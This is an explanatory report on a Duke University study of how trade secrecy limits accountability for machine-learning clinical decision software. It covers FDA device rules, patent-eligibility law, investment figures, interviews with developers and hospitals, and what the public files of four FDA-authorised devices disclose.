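# Arti Rai, Isha Sharma and Christina Silcox on accountability and secrecy in AI clinical decision software

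## The question Rai and her coauthors asked, and the law behind it

Clinical decision software informs, drives or automates decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Hospitals have used simple versions for years, such as programs that remind a physician when a patient is due for a colonoscopy. Such a program follows a schedule written by experts, which anyone can check. Newer programs use machine learning to derive rules from large collections of patient data, and a hospital that buys one may be unable to tell how it arrives at a result. This is partly because the mathematics is hard to interpret and partly because companies keep their data and models secret to make them harder to copy.

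In 2020 three researchers at Duke University asked how much developers of AI clinical decision software can keep secret while still letting regulators and hospitals judge its risks and benefits responsibly. They called this goal accountability, which for them starts with procedures that ensure a careful comparison of the software's risks and benefits with those of plausible alternatives, such as leaving the decision to a human.

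### The project

Arti Rai is a law professor who co-directed Duke's Center for Innovation Policy. Christina Silcox was a managing associate and Isha Sharma a senior research assistant at the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy. The Greenwall Foundation supported their yearlong study with a $196,000 grant, according to Duke Law's *Rai co-authors guidelines on the use of AI-enabled medical software* (2020). The foundation's summary, *Explainability and Trade Secrecy in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, describes the aim as developing practical policy proposals to address the conflict between the ethical need for explanation and "legitimate commercial needs for trade secrecy" in both regulated and unregulated software.

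The team held a private workshop in May 2019 and a public meeting in January 2020, both in Washington. Two publications followed. Silcox, Rai and Sharma's white paper, *Trust, but Verify* (September 2020), was a resource for developers, regulators and clinicians. Rai, Sharma and Silcox's academic article, *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software* (2020), appeared in the Journal of Law and the Biosciences. In the abstract of the article's preprint, Rai and her coauthors call on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), developers and hospitals to do more about the flow of information. In the published abstract, they add Congress to that list and announce suggestions on patent law and tort liability as well as FDA regulation.

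### How the software learns

The article covers only supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. The authors abbreviate clinical decision software of this kind as ML-CD; "machine-learning clinical software" is plainer. In the preprint Rai and colleagues explain the method with a hypothetical case from an essay that Rai wrote with the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*. Radiologists go through a set of mammograms and label those that show breast cancer. If they have done the job properly, the labels come close to "ground truth". Data scientists then divide the mammograms into three groups:

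1. From the training set, the learning algorithm derives the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an image into a prediction.
2. With the tuning set, the data scientists choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that affect what parameters the training produces.
3. On the test set, which they have held back, they measure how well the finished model performs.

*Trust, but Verify* uses the same example, but the label is whether the patient was eventually diagnosed with cancer. The choice of label matters because a model that learns from radiologists' readings can repeat their mistakes, while a later diagnosis would reveal some of the tumours they missed.

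The held-out test set has its own weakness because it comes from the same collection as the training data. Ideally, the authors write, developers would also test the model on a completely independent data set. Silcox and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why. Researchers trained algorithms on chest x-rays pooled from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. The algorithms most likely drew on features peculiar to each hospital's images as well as on signs of disease, and their performance did not carry over consistently to new hospitals.

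Rai and her coauthors narrowed the inquiry further. They considered only locked models, which do not change with new data once they are in use, because to their knowledge the FDA had cleared no other kind. Among the software's users, they studied hospitals and other institutions that provide care, but left out individual clinicians to keep the interviews manageable. They also left out insurers because, although they spoke to some informally, they could not find enough large ones that knew the technology.

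### Why the authors chose secrecy

An outsider may fail to understand a model for three reasons. It may be too complex, with too many input factors that depend on one another. It may be non-intuitive, so that experts can see the decision rules but can't make sense of them. Or the developer may be withholding the details to stop competitors from copying the product.

Rai and colleagues concentrate on deliberate secrecy, mainly because it is institutional behaviour, which the law can act on directly. A regulator can demand a data set but cannot make a non-intuitive rule intuitive. This does not establish that secrecy is the largest of the three obstacles, since a developer could publish everything and still leave physicians with a model that nobody understands. For software that cannot be explained, Silcox and colleagues rely instead on rigorous performance testing, including prospective tests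 in the workflow where the hospital plans to use it.

Secrecy is also a difficult policy problem because it does some good. A firm has more reason to invest in work it can keep from competitors. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information only while it stays secret, and a competitor who works out the secret by lawful reverse engineering may use it freely. Complexity therefore helps a developer who runs a model on its own servers, because a more complex model is harder to reconstruct from outside and attempts to do so may be easier to notice.

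Recent law had raised the value of secrecy as well. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2012 and 2014, made it harder to patent diagnostic methods and software, and in 2016 Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which created a uniform national framework for pursuing people who break confidentiality agreements. Privacy rules are another reason for secrecy. Keeping data secret may be the cheapest way to comply with them, and privacy is a more respectable reason for developers to refuse to share data than competitive advantage.

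Price and Rai argue that machine learning can reveal regularities in biology that scientists did not know about, and that deliberate secrecy around the tools restricts this kind of learning. That harm has little to do with the safety of any one product.

### Which software the FDA oversees

The FDA is the main public body that can require developers to show their evidence, but only for products within its jurisdiction. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives it broad power over medical devices, which are non-chemical items for diagnosing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease and can include software.

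Devices that need the agency's permission reach the market by three main routes. The least demanding is 510(k) clearance, for which the developer shows that the product is similar to a device already on the market. De novo review is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. *Beyond the 510(k)*, a study of that route, covers all 374 requests that developers submitted between 1997 and August 2023. Premarket approval is the most rigorous route and requires technical information and evidence from non-clinical and clinical investigations. Rai and colleagues knew of no machine-learning clinical software that had gone through anything stricter than de novo review.

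Much software needs none of the three. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed five categories of software function from the definition of a device, two of which are relevant here.

The first is administrative support, which includes "population health management". Developers and the FDA both appear to have read that phrase to cover tools that forecast which particular patients need extra help, although it suggests statistics about groups. Rai and her coauthors give the example of an algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Its designers used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. White patients use the health system more than Black patients do, so the algorithm gave them higher risk scores than equally ill Black patients, and it cut the number of Black patients flagged for extra care by more than half. If tools like this count as administrative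 support, their serious errors can escape FDA review.

The second category is decision support for clinicians. Software belongs to it, and so is not a device, if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
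3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review" the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them.

A program that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how much its developer discloses. If a program instead works from the radiologist's written report, the fourth criterion can determine whether it is a device, and in that case the law bears directly on secrecy.

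The FDA gives such a case in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A hypothetical product takes information from a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer tells users that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still considers the product a device because the physician does not learn which information from the record it considers, how independent the development and validation data were, how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove the recommendation. A developer of report-based software can therefore, in effect, choose to describe its data and method to clinicians or accept FDA oversight.

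### How the boundary has moved

The FDA has changed its interpretation of the criteria since 2016, although the criteria themselves are the same. Its guidance documents are not binding, but developers can learn from them which products the agency intends to pursue.

Rai and her coauthors worked from the FDA's draft guidance of September 2019. The draft treated software as "support" only if it informed a clinician's decision. Software that drove the decision, or that diagnosed or treated, always fell under the FDA's authority. To satisfy the review criterion, a developer had to disclose the intended use and user, the inputs, and the basis for the recommendation, including the data behind the algorithm. Rai and her coauthors found this hard to apply to machine learning. All of the draft's examples of reviewable software appeared to be rules-based. It was unclear whether a model that was opaque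 as a whole would qualify if a second program could supply an accepted rationale for each recommendation. The draft also did not address how certain a given recommendation was, which they thought a clinician needs to know.

Under the draft, however, the FDA would generally not regulate support software for conditions that were not serious, even if the software was opaque. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* describes how the agency sorted software by the seriousness of the condition, from seasonal allergies to cases where delay could cause death or lasting disability, and by how much its information mattered to the decision.

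The final version, issued in September 2022, was stricter than the draft. It dropped the leniency for lower-risk software, and many functions the FDA would have left unregulated under the draft might now face oversight, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The agency also dropped its lenient policy for software aimed at patients and caregivers (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Programs that gave one answer instead of a list of options, or that produced a risk score for a specific disease, now counted as devices. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

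The FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new one with a minor correction on 29 January. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicted the same risk for the next 24 hours would remain under oversight, because the physician would have too little time to review the basis for the prediction. Covington observes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate" or "time critical". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*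 that the agency can also withdraw its discretion later.

In 2019 the FDA was ready to overlook opacity if the condition was minor. Its new leniency extends to grave conditions, but only if the clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendation. Another of its examples is software that estimates the risk of death in the 90 days and the year after a lung transplant. Much therefore depends on how much a developer must reveal to make review possible. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data and the validation results, and wants adequate background on the sources "whether or not it is proprietary". A developer can provide all this without handing over the training data or the model. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA asks for less detail in the 2026 wording than it did before, and they call that welcome for companies with proprietary technology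 to protect. They also worry that risk scores may endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated.

The document says little about machine learning. It includes "AI/ML techniques" in a list of methods that a developer might summarise, but Covington finds no direct answer to how AI-enabled products could meet the criteria. An FDA official was asked about large language models at a town hall on 11 March 2026, titled *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The official restated the fourth criterion, replying that software using such a model may meet it if the software sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations, but did not explain how it could do so.

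Other parts of the framework are still changing. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), but the text of 29 January still lists it among existing policies. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The agency plans to issue final guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft guidance on generative AI in the coming year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

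### What the FDA can see and the public cannot

When software does fall under the FDA's authority, a company can keep information secret from competitors while disclosing it to the agency. The FDA can require companies to submit trade secrets, and it regularly does so for clinical trial data on medicines and manufacturing details of biologics. The Freedom of Information Act, which generally opens government records to the public, allows the agency to withhold such material as confidential commercial information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, government employees who disclose trade secrets face criminal penalties.

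Rai and her colleagues argue that, given these protections, developers should in principle be comfortable giving the FDA details of their models and training data. Developers could even submit the training data, learning algorithm, tuning process, parameters and hyperparameters, which would give the agency some ability to reproduce the model. Rai and her colleagues are less sure that this would achieve much in practice, since it was unclear whether the FDA had the resources to make good use of the information.

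The arrangement also depends on jurisdiction. A developer whose product falls under the enforcement discretion of January 2026 does not have to file an application. Unless the FDA questions the product, the hospital may be the only outsider able to ask how it was built.

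## What investors, developers and hospitals said about secrecy

How openly a developer answers a hospital's questions depends partly on what it would lose if a competitor heard the answers. A patent can reduce that loss because, unlike a trade secret, it still protects the invention after publication. The applicant has to describe the invention well enough for someone of "ordinary skill" in the field to make and use it, and in return may stop others from using it for a limited time. The conventional wisdom is that firms patent what competitors could reverse-engineer anyway and keep the rest secret.

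In practice, patents reveal less than this suggests. Rai and colleagues explain that the law lets applicants leave some experimentation to the reader, as long as it is not "undue". Applicants tend to file early in development and cannot add what they learn later. Patent examiners have about 19 hours for each application, which is too little time to push back hard against a sophisticated applicant who wants both a patent and secrecy for the same information. Still, a patent requires some disclosure, and small life-science firms have cited reluctance to disclose information as their main reason for not applying.

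Much of the useful information appears outside the patent. Once a firm has applied for one, it can describe its work in a journal with less fear of copying. The legal scholar Jason Rantanen calls this "peripheral disclosure". Studies that pair patents with papers find that the practice is common, particularly in the life sciences, where academics need publications and companies need peer-reviewed evidence to persuade buyers. A team at the University of Chicago applied for a patent in November 2010 and in 2011 published details of a neural network for judging breast lesions. Rai and colleagues think the application may have made the team and the university more comfortable with publishing.

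### How Mayo and Alice weakened patents

Two Supreme Court decisions made patent protection less dependable. In Mayo v. Prometheus (2012), the Court held that nobody can patent a law of nature, such as the correlation between a biomarker and a disease, unless the claim covers "something more" than the correlation. In Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), it applied similar reasoning to algorithms. Patents on software that uses an algorithm to make a diagnosis are vulnerable under both rulings.

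Rai and colleagues cite Colleen Chien and coauthors, who found that the Patent Office rejected 32% of applications for medical diagnostics in the month after Mayo, up from 7% before, and that the rate kept rising. Kate Gaudry and Samuel Hayim found that eligibility rejections also rose for AI applications, particularly after an appeals court interpreted the Supreme Court's test in 2016. New Patent Office guidance appeared to have lowered them by 2019. Rai and colleagues knew of no study that had counted rejections for clinical decision software.

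To see how this affected investment and secrecy, the team gathered investment figures and conducted interviews.

### What the investment figures show

Small firms usually depend on patents more than large firms, which have other ways to raise money and hold off competitors. If the court decisions had discouraged innovation, the effect would probably appear in venture capital funding for start-ups.

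On 15 December 2019 the team searched PitchBook, a commercial database that compiles investment deals from regulatory filings, news releases and websites. They selected deals that PitchBook had classed both as AI and machine learning and as decision or risk analysis in health care technology. The search returned 55 firms, and the team confirmed from public materials that all of them worked in health and advertised AI or machine learning. Companies use these terms loosely, so a few of these firms may not have belonged, and the search may have missed others.

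Venture capital and private equity investment in the group rose 26-fold from 2014 to 2019. Doubts about patents had clearly not driven investors away, but investment might have grown faster without those doubts. The team compared this growth with investment in AI for drug development, where Mayo and Alice should have mattered less because the AI is only a research tool and the resulting drug remained eligible for a patent throughout the period. From 2014 to 2018, investment grew 26-fold in AI for drug development and 14-fold in clinical decision software.

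Rai and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from the gap. Regulation and insurance coverage were fairly stable for drugs but in flux for clinical software, which could have made investors cautious regardless of patent law. The AI firms in drug development were not fully insulated from the rulings either, because a small firm with secrets but no patents may bargain from a weaker position with a large drug company and get a smaller share of the profits. Rai and colleagues concluded only that patents are "hardly a sine qua non" for products backed by venture capital but may be helpful.

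Even that modest conclusion depends on the end year. In 2019, investment in AI for drug development fell, for reasons the team could not explain, while the two figures for clinical software imply that investment in it nearly doubled. If the comparison had run to 2019, clinical software would have shown the faster growth. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a lack of patents held investment back.

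An earlier survey by David Taylor also leaves the question open. He found that venture capitalists who focus on software thought the two decisions were less harmful to their investment plans than those who focus on medical devices, biotechnology or drugs did. Machine-learning clinical software has features of both kinds of investment.

### What the interviewees guarded

The team also interviewed 26 people at 17 organisations, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes:

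| Category | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital firms | 4 | 5 |
| Small and academic developers | 5 | 6 |
| Large developers | 3 | 8 |
| Hospitals and other care providers | 5 | 7 |

All of the investors and developers named training data as a key competitive asset, and most thought it the most important one. The interview guide had an open question about the main sources of competitive advantage, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if the team had suggested the answer. Investors and developers were willing to share summary statistics, including demographic ones, but not the data itself. All but one would have withheld the data even from the FDA, unless the agency required access for market entry. Their reasons were more about competition than patients' privacy.

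Interviewees who discussed the trained model also wanted to protect its details. One small developer thought a neural network's weights and its numbers of layers and nodes were worth keeping confidential, even from the FDA. Silcox and colleagues describe the interviews somewhat differently in the white paper. They report that companies were not averse to showing regulators a model's details and hesitated mainly over training data.

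Developers had not had to test these positions. None knew of a case where the FDA had asked for full training data, and several mentioned the agency's limited capacity. All five hospitals agreed that they did not necessarily need details of the model. One said that even major health systems may lack the staff to use them, and another doubted that developers would share them even under a nondisclosure agreement. Hospitals wanted to know how well the software performed, including its sensitivity (the share of patients with a disease that it catches) and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). They were also interested in the demographic make-up of the training population. They did not emphasize testing on completely independent data, particularly for lower-risk software or where they planned to run their own tests.

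An academic developer disagreed with the others and argued that developers should be willing to share training data with the FDA, which can keep the data as a trade secret. This person also argued that summaries may not give the agency enough information. A model's performance may depend on subtle artifacts of the hospital where the data were collected, as seems to have happened with the pneumonia algorithms, and a summary of patients' ages and diagnoses would not reveal those artifacts.

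Most developers were ready to accept summary information as a compromise. A serious objection to relying on it is that testing at another hospital can show that a model fails there, but the FDA might need the original data to find out why.

### Why there was so little conflict

Silcox and colleagues report that conflicts over trade secrecy had "not been a significant issue so far". One explanation is that secrecy was doing little harm, since most products in use carried low to moderate risk and developers were generally willing to provide the summaries that hospitals wanted. Some health systems also tested every algorithm on their own patients' data before deciding whether to adopt it, which can expose poor performance even if the developer reveals nothing about the model. Greenwall Foundation's *Duke Law Professor Arti Rai, JD, Examines Challenge of Secret Data* (2022) links this preference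 for local testing to doubts about how relevant a product's results were to a system's own population.

The white paper also raises a "more troubling" possibility, that the lack of disputes was due to buyers asking for too little. Some hospitals did not appear to ask for performance data from an independent data set. Hospitals that ran local tests said other health systems lacked the resources to do so. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned that performance can decline as medical data change, but none described a systematic process for monitoring it. Several regarded FDA clearance as a mark of quality, although the agency had not been asking for full training data.

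The second explanation is more convincing when a hospital has neither independent results nor tests of its own. It might not notice a fault that secrecy had helped to conceal, so its lack of complaints is weak evidence that the software was safe. Hospitals also had little experience to base complaints on. Silcox and colleagues cite a January 2020 survey by Technology Review Insights in which only 10% of health care institutions had deployed an AI application and another 17% had pilot projects. Of the institutions that used AI or planned to, 74% intended to develop their own customised algorithms. This would avoid a vendor's secrecy but leave the hospital solely responsible for monitoring and updating the software.

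The interviews cannot show how many hospitals were in this position, because the team found interviewees through a private workshop to which it had invited convenient contacts and people they referred. Workshop participants also said that training data mattered competitively and that developers were not sharing them with the FDA. This does not independently confirm what interviewees said, since the team used the workshop to recruit them.

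Even a random sample of five hospitals would have been too small. If 45% of American hospitals insisted on independent test data, a random sample of five would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The five in the study were academic medical centres and other relatively large providers, which probably had more expertise than the average buyer. If they did not stress independent testing, smaller hospitals may well have been even less demanding, but the team did not interview any.

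The interview guide included a question for hospitals about what information was most useful to them, but none about independent data. The hospitals did not bring it up, which suggests that it was not a priority, but they might have said they valued it if asked. A sample like this can still identify motives and arguments, such as the academic developer's, that a survey might miss. The agreement among 12 investors and developers about training data is also hard to dismiss, since they named it unprompted and had an obvious commercial reason to guard it.

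### What other interview studies found

Secrecy caused more concern in England. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people there who worked on health care AI. Many worried about "competitive secrecy", Macrae's term for obstacles to sharing safety data, such as commercial sensitivity, reluctance to reveal weak performance and confusion about privacy law. One regulator said that developers' data are "not always open to academic validation and testing", sometimes because keeping them proprietary is part of the business model. Another said that companies believed they could not use patients' data to identify problems and improve their algorithms.

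Macrae's interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021, so they overlap with the Duke project and do not show that attitudes hardened after it. The difference may come from the choice of interviewees. Seventeen of Macrae's were regulators or standard-setters, whom the Duke team did not formally interview, and his questions were mainly about safety. His sample was also selective and partly recruited through referrals.

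Still, some of his participants gave reasons to doubt that buyers knew what to ask for. One said the biggest concern was "skilling-up" the National Health Service so that it could specify and procure the technology. A health care manager described a degree of "cloak and dagger" in discussions with developers about what a product did compared with what regulators had cleared it to do. One regulator suggested reconciling secrecy with scrutiny through a "half-way house" in which developers would give their data to a limited group of academics for evaluation.

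*Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, a 2026 interview study, quotes a participant who said that many vendors "hide behind intellectual property rights" and called for rules on transparency. Where legal responsibility was unclear, clinicians expected a system to provide transparent reasoning, decisions they could audit and evidence of robust performance, so that they could defend their own judgement. Rai and her coauthors had left individual clinicians out of their interviews. Clinicians responsible for a patient's treatment may want more information than the institution that buys the software, and the Duke interviews could easily have missed this.

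### Whether stronger patents would help

The investors and developers in the Duke study had heard that machine-learning patents were hard to get and enforce. One large developer valued them mainly as a defence against competitors that might sue over their own patents. Only one investor and one small developer thought more dependable patents would have other benefits. The investor wanted the Supreme Court or Congress to change the eligibility rules to help small firms attract capital and let them share information without nondisclosure agreements, including in peer-reviewed journals.

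Rai and colleagues argue cautiously that stronger patents could help small firms attract investment and make it safer for them to publish evidence that hospitals need. But they do not think stronger protection is "necessarily indicated", because the Supreme Court was responding to a real problem. Critics had complained that the Patent Office was granting software patents that were obvious, vague or too broad and that disclosed little. Some owners then used such patents to sue genuine innovators. Rai and colleagues ask Congress to weigh the benefits of stronger protection against these costs and to tie any such protection to better patent quality, including better disclosure in the patents.

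Better patents might encourage developers to publish their methods and test results, but would give them little reason to release their training data, which they guarded most closely. Silcox and colleagues note that patents and copyright do not cover raw data. A patent on the model would not stop a competitor from using leaked data to train a different one. The evidence that patent problems cause secrecy is also thin. Rai and colleagues mention in the preprint's abstract that some developers believe these problems contribute to secrecy, but do not repeat this in the published abstract.

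The law has since become less favourable to developers. On 18 April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled against the holder of four machine-learning patents in Recentive Analytics v. Fox. The patents concerned scheduling live events and television broadcasts, but the reasoning could apply to medicine. The court used the two-step Alice test, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) describes. A court first asks whether the claim is directed to something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If so, it looks for an inventive concept that adds enough to make the claim eligible.

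The court held that a patent fails if it merely applies "generic machine learning to new data environments" without disclosing an improvement to the models, as Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) reports. Claiming that the model is trained repeatedly or adjusts to new data does not help, because these features are inherent in machine learning, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit*. The court did accept that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025).

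A company that trains a standard neural network on an unusually good collection of scans therefore has a weak claim to a patent, although its product may be valuable. Its advantage is its data, which it can protect only by keeping them secret. A company that has improved the training method has a better chance of getting a patent, but must disclose the improvement to get it.

Congress could change this by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025, which would remove all of the exceptions that judges have added to the statute, including those applied in Mayo and Alice, according to Crane's *PERA* (2026). Senators Tillis, Coons, Blackburn and Hirono sponsor the Senate version, and Representatives Kiley and Peters sponsor the House version. C4IP (2026), a group led by former Patent Office directors that lobbies for the bill, argues that researchers and investors are abandoning promising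 diagnostics for lack of reliable protection. Federal Circuit judges also called on Congress to intervene when the court declined to rehear a diagnostics case in 2019, according to C4IP's *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026).

The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject on 14 July 2026. Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* reports that several senators strongly supported the bill, but others appeared worried about its effect on health care costs. Tillis signalled that he was willing to change the text in response to concerns about gene patents (McDermott 2026, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*). Congress had not passed the bill as of November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

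The bill would rewrite section 101 of the patent statute, which covers eligibility. The duty to disclose is in section 112, so broader eligibility would not by itself bring the improvement in patent quality that Rai and her coauthors made a condition of their support, but it might make patents more predictable. In *IP at a Crossroads* (2026), Stewart, who was acting head of the Patent Office at the start of the second Trump administration, contrasts durable protections set by Congress with rules that can change substantially under each administration. Durability matters to developers deciding whether to publish, because they cannot make the information secret again if a court later invalidates the patent.

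## What the public files of approved devices disclose

The interviews recorded what developers said they would share. To find out what had become public, Rai and colleagues examined four devices that the FDA authorised between July 2017 and May 2018. For each, they searched patents, scientific papers and the agency's decision summary, which explains why it allowed the device on the market. They looked for information on the training data, training method and evaluation, following a guide for physicians by Yun Liu and coauthors.

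All four devices had gone through de novo review, the strictest route then in use for such software. The FDA publishes more about these decisions than about 510(k) clearances, whose documents can omit even the basic technology. The agency's clearance document for Arterys Cardio DL, a program that analyses heart scans, does not mention machine learning, although the company advertised a "trained deep learning algorithm". The four devices also had patents, papers or both. Rai and colleagues therefore treated these files as a "high water mark". Information missing from them was probably missing for other products too.

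Rai, Sharma and Silcox did not request the full applications under the Freedom of Information Act, because they wanted to assess what was readily available and had heard informally that the FDA would heavily redact any reply. The table combines their findings with details from the FDA's files, which Innolitics, a medical-software firm, reproduces on its website.

| Device | Purpose | Public information on training data | Main tests |
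|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | Helps radiologists judge breast lesions on MRI scans | 543 or 652 lesions, with diagnoses, ages and scanner settings | One test on the training cases; 19 radiologists read 111 separate cases |
| ContaCT | Alerts a specialist to a suspected blocked artery in the brain | Scans from "multiple facilities"; further details redacted | 300 CT scans from two sites |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease in primary care | None found | Prospective study of 900 patients at 10 sites |
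| OsteoDetect | Marks wrist fractures on x-rays | None in the FDA summary; a later paper describes 34,990 x-rays, perhaps for another model | 1,000 x-rays from one site; 24 clinicians read 200 cases |

### QuantX

QuantX measures features of a breast lesion, such as its shape and how quickly it takes up contrast dye, and combines them into a single score. It then shows the radiologist known cases with similar values. The training cases also serve as the product's reference library, which may be why the FDA describes them so fully.

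The scans came from the University of Chicago, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and a radiology group in New Mexico. The summary lists the scanners, imaging settings, patients' ages and types of cancer. It also explains that the labels were based on a biopsy or, for benign lesions without one, on a clear follow-up scan at least 12 months later. Rai and colleagues point out that the summary gives no information on race or ethnicity.

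The size of the collection is uncertain. Rai and colleagues give 543 images, which matches the number of lesions in the FDA summary's table, but the text of the same summary, as reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX*, gives 652 lesions. The extra 109 lesions (56 benign and 53 malignant) nearly match the 111 cases in the separate reader study (57 non-cancerous and 54 malignant). The larger figure may therefore include most of the reader-study cases, but the FDA states that the two sets were independent, and the match could be a coincidence.

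The developer measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The software's AUC was 0.86 on the training cases, estimated with a resampling method that only partly corrects for testing software on its own training data. On the separate cases it was 0.75, and it fell to 0.71 when radiologists chose the points from which the software traced each lesion.

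The FDA warned that the result on training cases "cannot be considered an independent validation study". It also noted that the separate set contained deliberately difficult cases, so a lower score was to be expected. The file does not show how much of the drop came from harder cases and how much from an inflated first estimate. The FDA recorded as a further weakness that the developer had compared several candidate models on data meant for independent validation. Choosing a model this way tends to inflate its measured performance.

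In the reader study, 19 radiologists judged each of the 111 cases with conventional tools and then again with QuantX. Their average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. The p-value for this improvement was 0.041 by one statistical method and 0.055 by another, so only the first was below the usual 0.05 threshold. The study protocol had listed both methods without specifying which would determine whether the study had met its endpoint. The FDA concluded that the study "marginally met the primary endpoint". It also noted that the training materials had described the software optimistically, which might have biased the radiologists in its favour.

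This kind of disclosure is useful to a hospital because it shows how narrow the margin was. The file is less informative about the method. The FDA lists the features that the software measures, but refers to literature in the confidential application for the algorithm that combines them. The two patents contain no details of the algorithm either. The University of Chicago team's 2011 paper describes a neural network with 12 input features, but Rai and colleagues could not establish whether the product used the same model.

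### ContaCT

ContaCT analyses CT scans of patients with a suspected stroke. If it finds signs of a blocked large artery, it alerts a specialist while the radiologist reads the scan as usual.

The FDA summary contains a little information on the training data and process, although Rai and colleagues found none there or in the patent. According to the text on Innolitics, the training scans came from multiple facilities, and the developer trained the algorithm in three phases, the last of which set the threshold for an alert. The next sentence begins "The training cases are", and the rest is redacted. The public therefore cannot tell whether the two hospitals that supplied the test scans also supplied training scans.

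The FDA explains the decision rule more openly. The software traces the large vessels and sends an alert if the stretch filled with contrast dye is shorter than 60 millimetres. Two groups of clinicians, apparently independent of the company, later published results from their own hospitals and reported that the product used a convolutional neural network, a common design for analysing images.

On the 300 test scans, sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. Rai and colleagues write that the summary gives only the number of sites as information about how these scans were acquired. It lists criteria for including patients and excluding scans, but not the patients' demographic make-up. The public can see that the software met its performance goals, but the FDA redacted the goals themselves.

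About half of the test scans showed a blockage. At a hospital where only one scan in ten showed one, slightly more than half of the alerts would be false if accuracy stayed the same.

The developer also compared how long it took to notify a specialist, which averaged 7 minutes with ContaCT and 59 minutes with standard care. The comparison covered only 44 patients, all of whom had blockages that the software had detected and radiology reports that recorded when the specialist was told. The FDA acknowledged that this selection might introduce bias but judged the difference large enough to outweigh it.

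### IDx-DR

IDx-DR is for clinics without an eye specialist. It analyses photographs of a diabetic patient's retina and recommends whether to refer the patient. The primary care physician is not expected to look at the images. Because the device leaves so little to human judgement, its evaluation had to be persuasive, and that evaluation was the strongest among the four devices.

The developer recruited 900 patients at 10 primary care sites and tested the software as clinics would use it. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took further images with a different camera, and expert graders assessed them without knowing the software's result.

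Innolitics' *IDx-DR* shows how the sample shrank from 900 patients to 819. Eight did not complete the procedures, the graders could not assess 40 more, and the software gave no usable result for another 33. Among the rest, the software correctly identified 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. Unlike the ContaCT file, this one includes the targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

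Rai and colleagues found no description of the training data in the summary, the patent or the papers. The papers do explain the general method, in which neural networks detect different signs of disease and a separate algorithm combines their findings.

For many clinics, a prospective study may make up for the lack of information about training data, since it measures performance directly. It is less helpful for patients from groups the study barely included. Only 1.6% of participants, fewer than 15 people, were Asian. A clinic with many Asian patients might want to know whether the training data included more, but the public file does not disclose this.

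### OsteoDetect

OsteoDetect draws a box around a suspected fracture near the wrist. Rai and colleagues found nothing in the FDA summary about the software's training data or training process. Scientists at Imagen, the developer, published a paper in September 2018 that describes 34,990 wrist x-rays and a deep neural network, but it is unclear whether that network was the model the FDA had reviewed four months earlier.

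The main test used 1,000 x-rays from what the FDA calls an "independent dataset that had not been used for model development". The developer drew them at random from a "validation database". Rai and colleagues could not determine whether this database came from a separate source or was a portion of the original collection set aside for testing.

According to Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*, all 1,000 test images came from one site, over six months in 2016 and 2017. The AUC was 0.965, the highest of the four devices. If the training images came from the same site, the test would reveal little about how the software performs elsewhere.

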